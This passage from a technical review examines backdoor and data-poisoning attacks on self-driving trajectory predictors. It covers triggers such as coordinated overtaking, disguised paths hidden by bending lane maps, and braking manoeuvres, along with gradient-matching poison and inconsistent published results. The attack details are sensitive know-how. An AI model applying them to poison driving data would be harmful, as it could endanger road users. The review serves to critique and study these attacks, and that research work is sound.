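But a model that responds to the whole combination may have learned only part of it. The 2025 study *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* found this in driving policies, which control a car directly instead of forecasting paths. The intended trigger was two cars overtaking the self-driving car at the same time, but a single overtaking car also set off the backdoor. Adding training scenes that nearly matched the trigger, such as ones with a single overtaking car, and in which the self-driving car behaved correctly, fixed this.

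*IMPOSITION* never tested partial triggers. If its models had the same weakness, the calculation about rarity would no longer hold, because a manoeuvre that occurs in 5% of scenes would activate the backdoor on its own. The problem may be smaller here because the clean data already contain scenes in which one car performs one of these ordinary manoeuvres and a normal future follows. But scenes in which two of the three cars perform their parts are much rarer, and a model is most likely to confuse these with the full trigger.

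### Is the data poisoned?

According to its abstract, *IMPOSITION* does not require direct poisoning of the training data, because it uses a realistic scenario from that data as the trigger. This fairly describes how the altered scenes look, since they contain no foreign mark like the yellow square in *BadNets*, and a reviewer who inspects one vehicle at a time should see only normal driving.

This description is misleading because the attacker still alters scenes and supplies them to the victim, who trains the model on them. That is data poisoning under the usual definition. Without the altered scenes, the model would not learn to link the scenario to the attacker's chosen response.

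Comparing the downloaded files with the publisher's checksums would expose any scene altered after publication, however natural the driving looked. A developer who believed that nobody had touched the data might see no point in checking where it came from. The comparison would not help if the attacker had altered the scenes before the publisher released them.

### The rewrite and the objection from Lausanne

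Later in 2023 the team rewrote the paper, dropping the name *IMPOSITION*, the use of a scenario as the trigger and the claim about indirect poisoning. The new title includes "Data Poisoning", and the abstract describes poisoned samples. The trigger became an altered path, normally driven by one attacking vehicle. Two threshold-based measures, tCA and tASR, replaced the directional ones. They make success easier to count but don't distinguish a forecast of braking from a forecast of cutting in.

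Two experiments remain in the supplement to the CVPR paper. One is a "gray-box" test, in which the attacker's surrogate has the same design as the victim's model but a different random starting point and different settings. The other concerns a defence that inspects the network's internal vectors and relies on poisoned and clean scenes forming separate clusters. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues plotted these vectors from AgentFormer using t-SNE, which maps long vectors to two dimensions so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The clean and poisoned scenes overlapped, and they concluded that this type of defence cannot work against their attack.

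The plot does not support a conclusion that strong. t-SNE distorts distances, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the original vectors. The supplement mentions k-means, a standard clustering method, as a way to find such groups but reports no results from it. The scenes would also overlap if AgentFormer had barely learned the trigger, and the supplement gives no attack success rate with the plot.

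The first published criticism of *IMPOSITION* came in December 2023 from Messaoud and colleagues of EPFL in Lausanne and the research company Valeo.ai. They wrote that their attacks raise the model's error less and assume less about the attacker, and that their study covers more triggers. They did not test their attacks and the one in *IMPOSITION* on the same model. Their experiments used Autobot, and *IMPOSITION* gives no clean baseline, so the exact rise in error cannot be compared.

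The point about assumptions is stronger, at least for the optimised scenarios, which require a surrogate model to search against. The handcrafted scenarios in *IMPOSITION* need no surrogate, and neither do the triggers that Messaoud and colleagues defined by hand. A trigger performed by several vehicles also needs several drivers who can coordinate in traffic. Messaoud and colleagues got good results from a trigger in which one car copies another, but did not pursue it because the attacker would have to control both cars. They presented a version of their study at a Swiss transport conference in 2024, and its background section no longer includes the comparison with *IMPOSITION*.

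## A disguised trigger path and an altered road, 2023 to 2024

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues posted the rewritten attack in November 2023 and presented it at CVPR in June 2024. It needs only one attacking car. The attacker slightly changes that car's recent path and gives it a false future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. On a straight road the turn would look wrong to anyone who checked the data, so the attacker also bends the lanes until the car appears to be following one.

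### The trigger path

The attacker takes a recorded scene and picks the vehicle nearest to the self-driving car. This vehicle is both the trigger vehicle and the target vehicle, because its movement activates the backdoor and the model then mispredicts its future path. A wrong forecast for the nearest vehicle is also the most likely to change what the self-driving car does.

Next, the attacker shifts the car's observed positions, turning its path X into a new path δ(X), which is the trigger. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues search for this path with a surrogate model and the formula

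L = L_adv(Y, Ŷ) + α · L_dyn(δ(X)).

The first term measures how far the surrogate's forecast Ŷ is from the recorded future Y, and the attacker wants it to be large. It can be the ADE, the FDE, or the average deviation to the left or right. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the new path within the limits of the kinematic bicycle model.

The team took these vehicle limits from *AdvDO*, the 2022 attack on trained predictors, which also requires the new path to stay close to the original. A large change gives the car a different history, and a different forecast may then be correct. For example, a car that has been steering left for two seconds is probably about to turn left. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call their changes minor but give no limit in metres, so it is hard to judge how well their triggers meet *AdvDO*'s closeness requirement.

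The same step produces the implanted response. The paper gives the example of a turn towards the self-driving car, but it gives no rule for choosing the false future in a particular scene.

Because the search starts from the path in each scene, every scene gets its own trigger. Like the generated triggers for time series, these are hard to use on the road, because the attacker would have to compute a path that suits the surrounding traffic and drive it accurately within about two seconds. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested their triggers only on recorded scenes, so they did not have to solve this problem.

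### Bending the lanes to fit

Suppose the trigger vehicle is driving along a straight road at 8 m/s, with the self-driving car in the lane to its left. The attacker chooses a false future path that puts the vehicle 2.4 m to the left of its current line after 10 m of road and 7.5 m to the left of that line after 20 m. On the recorded road, this path cuts across two lanes.

The attacker hides this by shifting every lane point sideways, using the general formula that Bahari and colleagues introduced for testing predictors. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues chose the function

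f(s) = 5.75 · (1 − cos(2π · 0.015 · s)).

The paper does not define s, but it is presumably the distance in metres past the start of the bend. At 10 m, the angle is 2π × 0.015 × 10 = 0.94 radians and its cosine is 0.59, so the lane shifts by 5.75 × (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 m. The shift is 7.5 m at 20 m and peaks at 11.5 m, about three lane widths, at 33 m. The lanes then curve back and rejoin their original line at about 67 m.

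On the new road, the car from the example seems to keep to its lane, so the scene passes the clean-label check. The other vehicles' paths and the self-driving car's planned path move with the lanes.

The attacker also has to check that a car could take the altered road at its recorded speed. The bend is tightest at its start and at its furthest point, where its radius is about 20 m. With a typical grip coefficient of 0.7, a car can take that curve at no more than about 11.6 m/s, or 35 m in the three seconds of an Argoverse forecast. A car recorded at 15 m/s would cover 45 m. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues shorten any path that is longer than a car could manage on the altered road.

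### From a bent road to a learned trigger

The attacker has to make the false future look right, but cannot move real lanes. Training on bent roads therefore somehow has to make the model produce the implanted response when the trigger path appears on an ordinary road.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues use gradient matching for this, as in *Sleeper Agent*. The attacker's loss is the distance between the surrogate's forecast and the implanted response when the surrogate receives the trigger path and the original lanes. The training loss comes from the scenes with bent lanes. The attacker adjusts the bends until the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions.

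In the pseudocode, the attacker starts with a random bend for each chosen scene and makes 250 adjustments, retraining the surrogate on the partly finished poison along the way. The team set a parameter R to 4, which probably means four retrainings, which would come after steps 50, 100, 150 and 200.

The reported settings do not fit this description. The team write that they chose the values 5.75 and 0.015 "empirically" for the best results. These values completely determine the shape of the bend, so if every scene uses them, the 250 steps have nothing to adjust except perhaps where the bend begins. They cannot be starting values, because the pseudocode starts from random bends. They might be upper limits, but the team do not describe them that way.

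None of the experiments compares optimised bends with fixed or random ones, so a single hand-picked bend could produce most of the attack's effect, and gradient matching could add little.

### What a poisoned scene contains

The paper also describes the poisoned scenes in three different ways.

| Part of the paper | Observed path of the trigger vehicle | Lanes | Recorded future |
|---|---|---|---|
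| Threat model and overview | Trigger | Bent | Implanted response |
| Pseudocode | Original | Bent | Implanted response |
| Equations for the training loss | Original | Bent | Original |

According to the threat model, the attacker makes a poisoned scene by inserting the trigger and replacing the correct future trajectory. The model trains on the trigger and the implanted response together, so it can learn the link directly, as in *BadNets*, and the bent road only has to make the scene look plausible.

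In the pseudocode, the trigger never enters the training data. The model trains on a car that has an ordinary history and follows a curved road. This is correct behavior with no obvious connection to the trigger, so the attack would depend entirely on gradient matching. The training equations also omit the trigger, but they pair the bent lanes with the car's original future, which presumably moves with the lanes.

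When discussing defences, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues write that the triggers are not directly observable in the training data. In the supplement, however, they say that smoothing the training paths barely weakens the attack because the triggers resemble normal paths. This resemblance would matter only if the triggers were among the paths being smoothed.

A developer who screens training data for odd vehicle histories might find the poison if the first description is correct, but not if either of the other two is. The pseudocode fits the *Sleeper Agent* method best and is probably what the team ran, although the paper does not confirm this.

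### Counting successes in metres

To score the attack, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a clean model on the same scenes. The clean accuracy, tCA, is the share of clean scenes in which the backdoored model's error is less than 0.5 m worse than the clean model's. The attack success rate, tASR, is the share of scenes with the trigger in which the backdoored model's error is more than 1 m worse. The error can be either the ADE or the FDE, so each experiment has two values of each metric.

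Suppose the clean model has an ADE of 0.6 m on a clean scene and the backdoored model has 0.9 m. The difference is 0.3 m, so the scene counts towards tCA. With the trigger added, the clean model's ADE is 1.4 m and the backdoored model's is 3.5 m. The backdoored model is 2.1 m worse, so the attack counts as a success.

The 1 m threshold is the space a car has on either side when it drives in the middle of its lane. The team chose a stricter threshold for clean scenes so that tCA would pick up slight damage that a developer might notice.

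*IMPOSITION* left open the problem that an optimised trigger may also mislead a clean model. Comparing the two models scene by scene solves it. In the example, the trigger raises the clean model's ADE from 0.6 m to 1.4 m, and tASR does not count that increase as an effect of the backdoor.

However, tASR counts any forecast that gets more than 1 m worse, in any direction, so it does not measure whether the model learned the implanted response. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues define an effective attack as one in which the model behaves as the attacker desires, but they do not report the distance between the triggered forecasts and the implanted response. Their figures show that the trigger disrupts the forecasts, but not how much control it gives the attacker.

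### Results on six predictors

In the main experiments, the attacker poisons 5% of the training scenes and always uses a surrogate model whose design differs from the victim model's. Two of the six victim models, PGP and LaPred, predict paths on nuScenes and rely heavily on the lane layout. The other four use Argoverse. HiVT and MMTransformer are attention-based, LaneGCN is a graph network built on the lane map, and TNT picks likely end points and then fills in the paths. The table gives all the ADE results, in metres. "Before" is the clean model's error on clean scenes, and the next two columns are the backdoored model's errors.

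| Victim | Surrogate | Before | Clean scenes | Scenes with trigger | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | PGP | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89.1% | 77.0% |
| PGP | LaPred | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| HiVT | TNT | 0.66 | 0.82 | 3.54 | 94.9% | 91.0% |
| HiVT | MMTransformer | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| HiVT | LaneGCN | 0.66 | 0.88 | 3.43 | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| TNT | HiVT | 0.95 | 2.09 | 2.83 | 73.2% | 88.2% |
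| TNT | MMTransformer | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| TNT | LaneGCN | 0.95 | 1.32 | 2.76 | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| MMTransformer | HiVT | 0.70 | 1.39 | 3.16 | 84.2% | 78.6% |
| MMTransformer | TNT | 0.70 | 1.56 | 2.91 | 80.4% | 77.9% |
| MMTransformer | LaneGCN | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| LaneGCN | HiVT | 0.71 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| LaneGCN | TNT | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86.5% | 89.2% |
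| LaneGCN | MMTransformer | 0.71 | 1.01 | 3.48 | 88.0% | 88.2% |

The attack works best on HiVT. With an MMTransformer surrogate, HiVT's error rises by only 9 cm on clean scenes but reaches 3.67 m with the trigger. Its FDE rises from 0.96 m to 1.04 m on clean scenes and to 5.21 m with the trigger.

The clean errors are so low that they are probably minADE scores, although the paper calls them ADE. If so, even the best of HiVT's candidate paths is 3.67 m off on average when the trigger appears. But minADE would miss some successful attacks. A planner might brake because one candidate path shows the car cutting in, yet the score would stay low if another candidate were correct.

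The attack is weakest against TNT with a HiVT surrogate. The model's ADE on clean scenes more than doubles, from 0.95 m to 2.09 m, and the trigger adds only 0.74 m more. In 73.2% of clean scenes the error rises by less than 0.5 m, so it must rise by at least 2.9 m on average in the rest to raise the overall mean by 1.14 m. A developer who tested this model would probably reject it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues suggest that TNT could not easily learn the scenes made with HiVT, but they did not test this explanation.

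MMTransformer's clean error roughly doubles with every surrogate, even though its tCA stays above 80%. The paper says that performance fell significantly on both clean and poisoned scenes, but still calls the attack unnoticeable.

Its summary of the results is also selective. It pairs a clean accuracy of 91% for PGP with a success rate above 83%, but the accuracy is based on ADE and the success rate on FDE. Based on ADE, the success rate is 74.2%. The summary mixes the measures in the same way for HiVT, where it makes little difference.

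HiVT is the most accurate of the four Argoverse models and has the highest attack success rate. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues present this as evidence that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more robustness. MMTransformer is the second most accurate before the attack and has the lowest attack success rates. Four models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

### Choosing the scenes to poison

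The attacker also decides which scenes to alter. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues chose those with the largest gradients, as in *Sleeper Agent*. They compared this with choosing scenes at random, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Victim | tASR, random choice | tASR, largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 86.1% | 91.1% |
| TNT | 83.7% | 90.7% |
| MMTransformer | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| LaneGCN | 70.7% | 89.2% |

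The choice of which scenes to alter matters most for LaneGCN, where it raises the attack's success rate by more than 18 percentage points. Altering randomly chosen scenes still disrupts at least 70% of forecasts, so an attacker who can't choose the scenes would lose some of the effect but not most of it.

Poisoning more of the training data worsens clean performance. When the attacker alters half of the training scenes, TNT's tCA falls to 71% and LaneGCN's to 42.1%. LaneGCN then does noticeably worse on more than half of its clean scenes, so it hardly counts as backdoored, because it fails the first condition in *BadNets*.

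### Changing what the attacker knows

In the main experiments, the attacker has the entire training set. To relax this assumption, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues gave the attacker a random 80% or 50% of Argoverse and used HiVT and MMTransformer as each other's surrogates.

| Share of data available | HiVT: tCA | HiVT: tASR | MMTransformer: tCA | MMTransformer: tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 91.1% | 84.2% | 78.6% |
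| 80% | 93.6% | 90.9% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 86.1% | 70.6% | 72.4% |

When the attacker has only half of the data, the attack's success rate falls by 5 or 6 points and clean accuracy falls by 12 to 14. The team attribute the larger drop in clean accuracy to their method, which optimises for effect and not for stealth. The success rate against MMTransformer rises slightly when the attacker has only 80% of the data. The team report one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of a point or so may be chance.

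Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also tested the attack on models that take the map in a different format. All six models in the main experiments take the lanes as lists of coordinates, while Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take an image of the road. The team attacked both on nuScenes, using PGP as the surrogate. They report high clean accuracy and high success rates at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, although clean accuracy declines as the poisoning rate increases. This is plausible because the attacker alters the map before any model converts it, so the bend appears in the image as well as in the coordinates.

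The grey-box test instead gives the attacker a surrogate with the same design as the victim model. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report that the attack's success rate rises from 91.1% to 96.2% against HiVT and from 78.6% to 85.9% against MMTransformer. Clean accuracy also improves, by 2.6 and 5.2 points respectively.

These gains are small compared with those in *Witches' Brew*, where poison made with a single surrogate worked over five times as often on the same type of network as on another. There are at least two possible reasons, and no experiment has separated their effects. A bend that moves a lane by several metres is a much larger change than a faint shift in pixel values, and may affect different networks in more similar ways. Success under tASR is also easier to achieve, since the forecast only has to get 1 m worse, whereas *Witches' Brew* required a particular wrong label.

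### Noise in the observed path

A self-driving car's sensors never measure another car's position exactly, and a driver cannot follow a planned trigger path exactly, so a trigger that failed after a small deviation would be useless on the road. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues therefore added noise to both the clean and the triggered test scenes.

They used k-means clustering to sort Argoverse trajectories into 64 groups of similar shape, then drew random noise with each group's mean and variance. They reported that the attack's success rate fell from 95.30% to 90.46% and concluded that the attack withstands noise.

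Noise of this kind reflects how much vehicles' paths differ from one another, not a tracker's position error or a driver's deviation from a planned path. The supplement also does not give the noise's size in metres, which makes it difficult to relate the test to a real sensor.

The starting figure is suspicious as well. In the main paper, the attack on HiVT has a tCA of 95.30% and a tASR of 91.11%, but in the noise test these two numbers are reversed. If someone swapped the columns by mistake, noise lowers the success rate from 91.11% to 83.37%, a loss of nearly 8 points instead of 5, and the 90.46% is clean accuracy. The attack would still work in most scenes.

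The supplement's test of different thresholds starts from the same reversed numbers.

| Threshold for tCA | tCA | Threshold for tASR | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 96.04% | 1 m | 95.30% |
| 0.5 m | 91.11% | 1.5 m | 93.66% |
| 0.25 m | 84.51% | 2 m | 89.18% |

Swapping values does not fix this table. Exchanging only the two standard values, at 0.5 m and 1 m, gives success rates of 91.11%, 93.66% and 89.18%. The success rate would then rise when the threshold goes from 1 m to 1.5 m, which is impossible because every forecast that gets more than 1.5 m worse also gets more than 1 m worse. Exchanging the whole columns puts 93.66% and 96.04% at the standard thresholds, and neither figure matches the main paper. The table therefore cannot support the claim that the attack holds up under stricter thresholds, though the claim may be true.

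### Two experiments with the same success rates

The most serious inconsistency is in the November 2023 version of the paper, where the tables for two different experiments list identical success rates in all 16 cells. In one experiment, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues varied the number of trigger vehicles from one to four, always taking those nearest to the self-driving car. In the other, they varied the poisoning rate from 5% to 50% and chose the scenes by their gradients.

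| Trigger vehicles | Poisoning rate | HiVT | TNT | MMTransformer | LaneGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91.11% | 90.74% | 79.99% | 89.24% |
| 2 | 10% | 94.29% | 92.65% | 80.07% | 90.37% |
| 3 | 20% | 95.47% | 95.78% | 84.63% | 91.58% |
| 4 | 50% | 98.02% | 96.22% | 87.27% | 93.23% |

The first row should match, because one vehicle and 5% poisoning are the standard settings in both experiments. The other 12 cells should differ, because identical values would be correct only if adding a second vehicle had the same effect as doubling the amount of poison, to a hundredth of a percentage point, on four different networks.

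LaneGCN's clean accuracy (tCA) is 69.2% with four trigger vehicles and 42.1% at a poisoning rate of 50%. TNT's is 73.1% and 71%, respectively. These are evidently different models, which makes it even less likely that their success rates match exactly by coincidence.

The poisoning-rate table may be the one that is wrong. It lists LaneGCN's success rate with randomly chosen scenes as 83.66% at a 10% poisoning rate. The vehicle table has the same number in the same position, where it is LaneGCN's clean accuracy with two trigger vehicles. The jump in LaneGCN's success rate with random scenes is also unusually large, at 13 points from 5% to 10% poisoning, compared with 3 to 5 points for the other models. Perhaps someone made the poisoning-rate table from a copy of the vehicle table and didn't replace all the old numbers, but this is a guess, and the error could have gone the other way.

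The main black-box results and the comparison of random and gradient-based choice at a 5% poisoning rate do not depend on either table. If the poisoning-rate table is wrong, there is no reliable evidence on how much gradient-based choice helps at higher rates. If the vehicle table is wrong, the claim that extra trigger vehicles strengthen the attack is unsupported. That claim is less useful to an attacker than the one about gradient-based choice, because HiVT's clean accuracy drops from 95.3% with one trigger vehicle to 71.3% with four, and each extra vehicle needs a driver.

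## December 2023: hand-designed braking triggers

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used a surrogate model to compute both their trigger and their bent roads. In December 2023, Messaoud and colleagues tested an attack that needs no surrogate and no optimisation. When one car brakes to a stop, the backdoored model forecasts that a different car will brake or turn right. Altering 5% of the training scenes was enough to implant the backdoor with the best version of this trigger.

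The study used one predictor, Autobot, and one dataset, nuScenes. Unlike the lane-bending attack, in which one car was both trigger vehicle and target vehicle, this attack involves two cars. The attacker drives the trigger vehicle, and a stranger drives the target vehicle normally.

### Four kinds of trigger

Messaoud and colleagues sorted possible triggers into four types and tested at least one of each.

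- **Spatial:** a car is in a particular place. In the tests, it was 25 m ahead of the target vehicle along the lane, or 25 m behind it.
- **Temporal:** a car performs a manoeuvre at a random position around the target vehicle. One version was braking to a stop. The other was a pattern of slowing down, speeding up and slowing down again, which the team found by clustering nuScenes and chose because it was rare.
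- **Behavioural:** two cars move in a related way. The team inserted a car that copied the movement of another car in the scene.
- **Composite:** a car performs a manoeuvre in a particular place. The team tested braking behind the target vehicle.

They also considered triggers in the map, such as a certain type of crosswalk, but left them for later work. Predictors use different map formats, and some keep only the lane centrelines, so a crosswalk might not be included in the network's input.

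The implanted response was either braking or a right-hand curve. Most paths in nuScenes are straight, so both responses differ clearly from what the model normally learns. The braking response keeps the target vehicle on its recorded path but shortens the distance it covers. The curve changes only the vehicle's sideways movement, which can take it off the road.

### The braking formula

For the braking trigger, the attacker needs a path that suits the speed of each car. Messaoud and colleagues assume that the car slows at a constant rate and stops after t′ seconds. Its speed at time t is then v₀(1 − t/t′), where v₀ is its speed at the start, and adding up that speed over time gives the distance travelled:

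s(t) = v₀ · (t − t² / (2t′)).

They set t′ to 2 seconds, the length of the history that Autobot receives. A car that starts at 10 m/s decelerates at 5 m/s², covering 7.5 m in the first second and 10 m in total. Since nuScenes records a position every half second, the trigger consists of four steps of 4.4 m, 3.1 m, 1.9 m and 0.6 m.

The car must always stop within 2 seconds, so how hard it brakes depends on its starting speed. From 2 m/s, it decelerates at 1 m/s², as in an ordinary stop at a red light. From 20 m/s, the formula gives 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. With a grip coefficient of 0.7, the limit is about 6.9 m/s², so a car could perform the trigger only from 13.7 m/s (49 km/h) or less. Messaoud and colleagues say they based the formula on sliding friction, but it contains no friction coefficient and so doesn't limit the deceleration. Many cars in city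 traffic drive slowly enough to stop this way, but some of the poisoned scenes may contain stops that no car could make.

### Why position alone works badly

To test each backdoor, the team added the trigger to every evaluation scene and measured how far the forecast was from the implanted response. They also measured the ordinary error on clean scenes. The clean model has an ADE of 3.5 m and an FDE of 7.8 m on these scenes.

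To judge the results, readers also need to know how far the clean model's predictions are from the braking response. Messaoud and colleagues give this distance only indirectly, but it works out at about 8.4 m on average and 21 m at the last step. All the backdoored models learned the braking response. The table shows their results in metres, with the ADE first and the FDE in brackets.

| Trigger | Distance from response, 10% poisoned | Distance from response, 30% poisoned | Error on clean scenes |
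|---|---|---|---|
| Car 25 m ahead | 5.6 (12.9) | about 3.4 (6) | 3.9 (9) |
| Car 25 m behind | 5.9 (13.7) | about 3.4 (6) | 3.9 (9) |
| Braking, random position | over 6.4 (15) | 4.1 (8.8) | 5.2 (11.9) |
| Slow, fast, slow, random position | not given | 2.9 (4.9) | 3.8 (8.7) |

The clean-scene errors for the two manoeuvres are from models with 30% poisoning. For the two positions, the team give a single figure without stating the poisoning rate.

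At 10% poisoning, a position trigger moves the forecast only about a third of the way towards the response. According to Messaoud and colleagues, this is probably because clean scenes with a car in the same place contradict the poisoned ones. *IMPOSITION* tried to avoid this problem by using rare triggers.

Suppose a car is in the trigger position in 20% of clean scenes. With 10% of the data poisoned, 18% of all training scenes show a car there with a normal future, and 10% show one there with the braking response. A model that favours the more common outcome will mostly forecast normal driving. With 30% poisoned, the shares are 14% and 30%, so braking becomes the more common outcome. The 20% is invented, but the measured results follow this pattern. With 30% poisoned, however, the model also forecasts braking in clean scenes where a car is in that position, so its clean error rises.

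Braking at a random position works even less well. At 30% poisoning, the model's clean ADE rises from 3.5 m to 5.2 m, which a developer would probably notice. Like a position trigger, braking near another car is common in ordinary traffic, and the model also has to recognise the manoeuvre wherever it happens. The slow-fast-slow pattern does much less damage on clean scenes, which fits the team's observation that triggers work best when they are rare in the data. However, the pattern is fixed, so the attacker has to drive it at one particular speed.

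The behavioural trigger appears to work very well, but its published figures are inconsistent. Messaoud and colleagues write that at 10% poisoning, the ADE on scenes with the trigger deviates by no more than 2 cm, presumably from the clean baseline of 3.5 m, and that raising the poisoning rate to 30% improves the ADE from 2.9 m to 2.4 m. If 2.9 m is the result at 10%, it is 60 cm from the baseline, not 2 cm. The 2024 conference version repeats these numbers.

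### Braking in a particular place

The composite trigger uses the same braking manoeuvre but always places the braking car behind the target vehicle, a combination much rarer than either the braking or the position alone. If a car brakes to a stop behind the target vehicle in 1% of clean scenes, and the attacker poisons 5% of the data, about 84% of the training scenes that contain the trigger also contain the implanted response.

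Autobot is also well suited to learning the combination. It alternates between attention over time, which compares one vehicle's positions at different moments, and attention over vehicles, which compares vehicles with each other. The first can represent braking, and the second can represent the distance between two cars. No experiment has isolated the effect of this design, but *Don't Watch Me* found something similar in driving controllers, where a network needed both memory and attention to learn the trigger reliably.

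When 5% of the training data is poisoned, the forecast is about as close to the implanted response as an ordinary forecast is to the true trajectory. For braking, the distance between the forecast and the implanted response falls from about 8.4 m in the clean model to roughly 3.5 m. The error on clean scenes increases by less than 1 m for both braking and the curve.

Messaoud and colleagues also checked how far the trigger pushes the forecast away from the path that the target vehicle really took.

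| Implanted response, 5% poisoned | ADE from the true path | FDE from the true path |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.5 m → 6.7 m | 8.1 m → 16.4 m |
| Right-hand curve | 3.5 m → 4.6 m | 8 m → 11.7 m |

The increase in final error understates the curve's effect on direction. If a forecast already ends 8 m too far along the road, raising its final error to 11.7 m by sideways movement alone requires shifting the end point by √(11.7² − 8²), or about 8.5 m, which is more than two lanes. This figure is only a rough guide to a typical scene, because averages over many scenes do not combine in exactly this way.

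The team do not report, as a control, how far a clean model's forecast moves from the true path when a car brakes behind the target vehicle. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' tASR includes such a control. The omission probably makes little difference here, since there is no obvious reason for a clean model to forecast a sudden stop, and this attack does not use the optimised triggers that can distort a clean model's forecasts.

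In the conference version, Messaoud and colleagues propose the miss rate as the formal measure of a successful attack, but they report no miss rates. They report how far the attack moves the average forecast, but not how often it works. The text also still contains an editing note where the reference for the definition should be.

### Training on nothing but poison

Messaoud and colleagues raised the poisoning rate in steps up to 100%. At that rate, every training scene contains the composite trigger and the implanted response, yet the model's error on the braking response stays above 2 m in both ADE and FDE. Its error on the curve response hardly drops below the clean model's ordinary error.

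They suggest that the response is hard to learn because it varies between scenes with the vehicle's starting speed and path. This is plausible for braking. The model can estimate the speed from the four observed positions, but the response follows the vehicle's recorded future path, and the model cannot determine which way that path goes at a junction.

The way the team built the curve response may be a better explanation. They changed only the sideways movement and left the progress along the road as recorded. The model still has to predict whether the driver sped up or slowed down during those six seconds, and learning to turn right does not help with that. If misjudged speed accounts for most of the clean model's 7.8 m final error, much of that error will remain however well the model learns the curve.

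The attacker therefore controls the kind of mistake in the forecast better than the exact positions it predicts. A planner may react to a car that seems to be turning right, even if the forecast is several metres off along the turn.

### Five candidate paths

The results so far come from models that output a single path. Messaoud and colleagues repeated the composite attack on a model that outputs five candidate paths, and it learned the trigger about as well. Raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 30% brought predictions 40 cm closer to the braking response but made almost no difference for the curve.

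Scores with five candidate paths are harder to interpret because they count only the best one. A clean model never trained on the braking response or the curve, yet the closest of its five paths is on average 3.3 m from the braking response and 2.7 m from the curve. One of the five will often be slow or bend to the right. A low score on triggered scenes is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than it is with a single path.

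Messaoud and colleagues suggest that the same scoring rule could also hide damage the poison does to the other candidates on clean scenes, but they leave this for later work.

The paper does show all the candidate paths in two randomly chosen test scenes, using models with 30% poisoning. In one scene, the trigger makes the paths much shorter and draws them closer together. In the other, the paths follow the vehicle's true course until the trigger appears, then all bend towards the implanted curve. Even a planner that considered every candidate would have found no correct path in the second scene. Two scenes are too few to establish how often this happens, and both models were trained with six times as much poisoned data as the attack needs.

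### A trigger from behind

In the composite attack, the braking car is behind the target vehicle. A car stopping some distance behind gives a driver little reason to brake or turn right. Messaoud and colleagues call such a car non-causal, meaning that its behaviour should not influence the target vehicle's future motion.

Placing the trigger behind the target vehicle makes the experiment easier to interpret. If a car 25 m ahead brakes to a stop, the target's driver may well brake too, so a forecast of braking would be sensible, but the same forecast is wrong when the stopping car is behind. This position also lets the attacker stay out of the target's way, although any traffic behind the attacker has to cope with the sudden stop.

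Unpoisoned predictors also respond to irrelevant vehicles. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every road user that could affect the self-driving car's behaviour. Five people labelled each scene, and one vote was enough for a road user to count as causal. Even under this generous rule, only 13% of road users counted as causal, on average.

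Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the road users that had no influence on the car and ran three types of predictor again. The deletions did not change the correct forecast, but the minADE changed by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 m per scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error. These averages ignore the direction of the change, because forecasts improved in many scenes and the gains would otherwise partly cancel out the losses. The error changed little in most scenes, but by more than 1 m in a few. In one example, the model no longer forecast the right turn that the car made.

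More recent predictors have the same problem. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used Shapley values to measure how much each nearby road user helps or harms a forecast. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding one road user over all possible combinations of the others.

Suppose a target vehicle has two neighbours, A and B. The forecast error is 4 m with neither, 3 m with A alone, 4.4 m with B alone and 3.6 m with both. Adding A reduces the error by 1 m if B is absent and by 0.8 m if B is present, so its value is −0.9 m. Adding B raises the error by 0.4 m or 0.6 m, so its value is +0.5 m. The model would do better if it ignored B. (Jost and colleagues mostly used a probability-based error instead of metres, and sampled the combinations because there are too many to try them all.)

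They found that a few road users improve the forecast and a larger number make it worse. The two effects nearly cancel out, so including neighbouring road users improves predictions little. For QEANet, a predictor trained on nuScenes, the harmful effect was much stronger on new scenes than on the training scenes, which suggests that the model had memorised irrelevant details. Which neighbours were useful also varied between training runs of the same model design.

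Some of this comes from hindsight. Jost and colleagues calculate the values using the path the vehicle actually took, so a neighbour can count as helpful because it happened to push the forecast in the right direction. This makes a forecast based only on the helpful neighbours look better than any real system could achieve. Hindsight does not explain why the harm is greater on new scenes.

Models that drive a car directly show a related weakness. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that two learned driving models left the road more often when researchers removed surrounding vehicles at random in a test on 10,000 scenes, even though this should have made driving easier.

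All this makes the result with the car behind less surprising. Ordinary training does not teach a predictor to ignore irrelevant vehicles, so a connection from the braking car to the forecast may already exist, and the poison only has to strengthen it. The strengthening is considerable: deleting dozens of irrelevant road users typically changes a clean model's error by a fraction of a metre, while one braking car adds 3.2 m to the backdoored Autobot's. (The models and datasets differ, and Roelofs and colleagues scored the best of six paths, so the gap is only indicative.)

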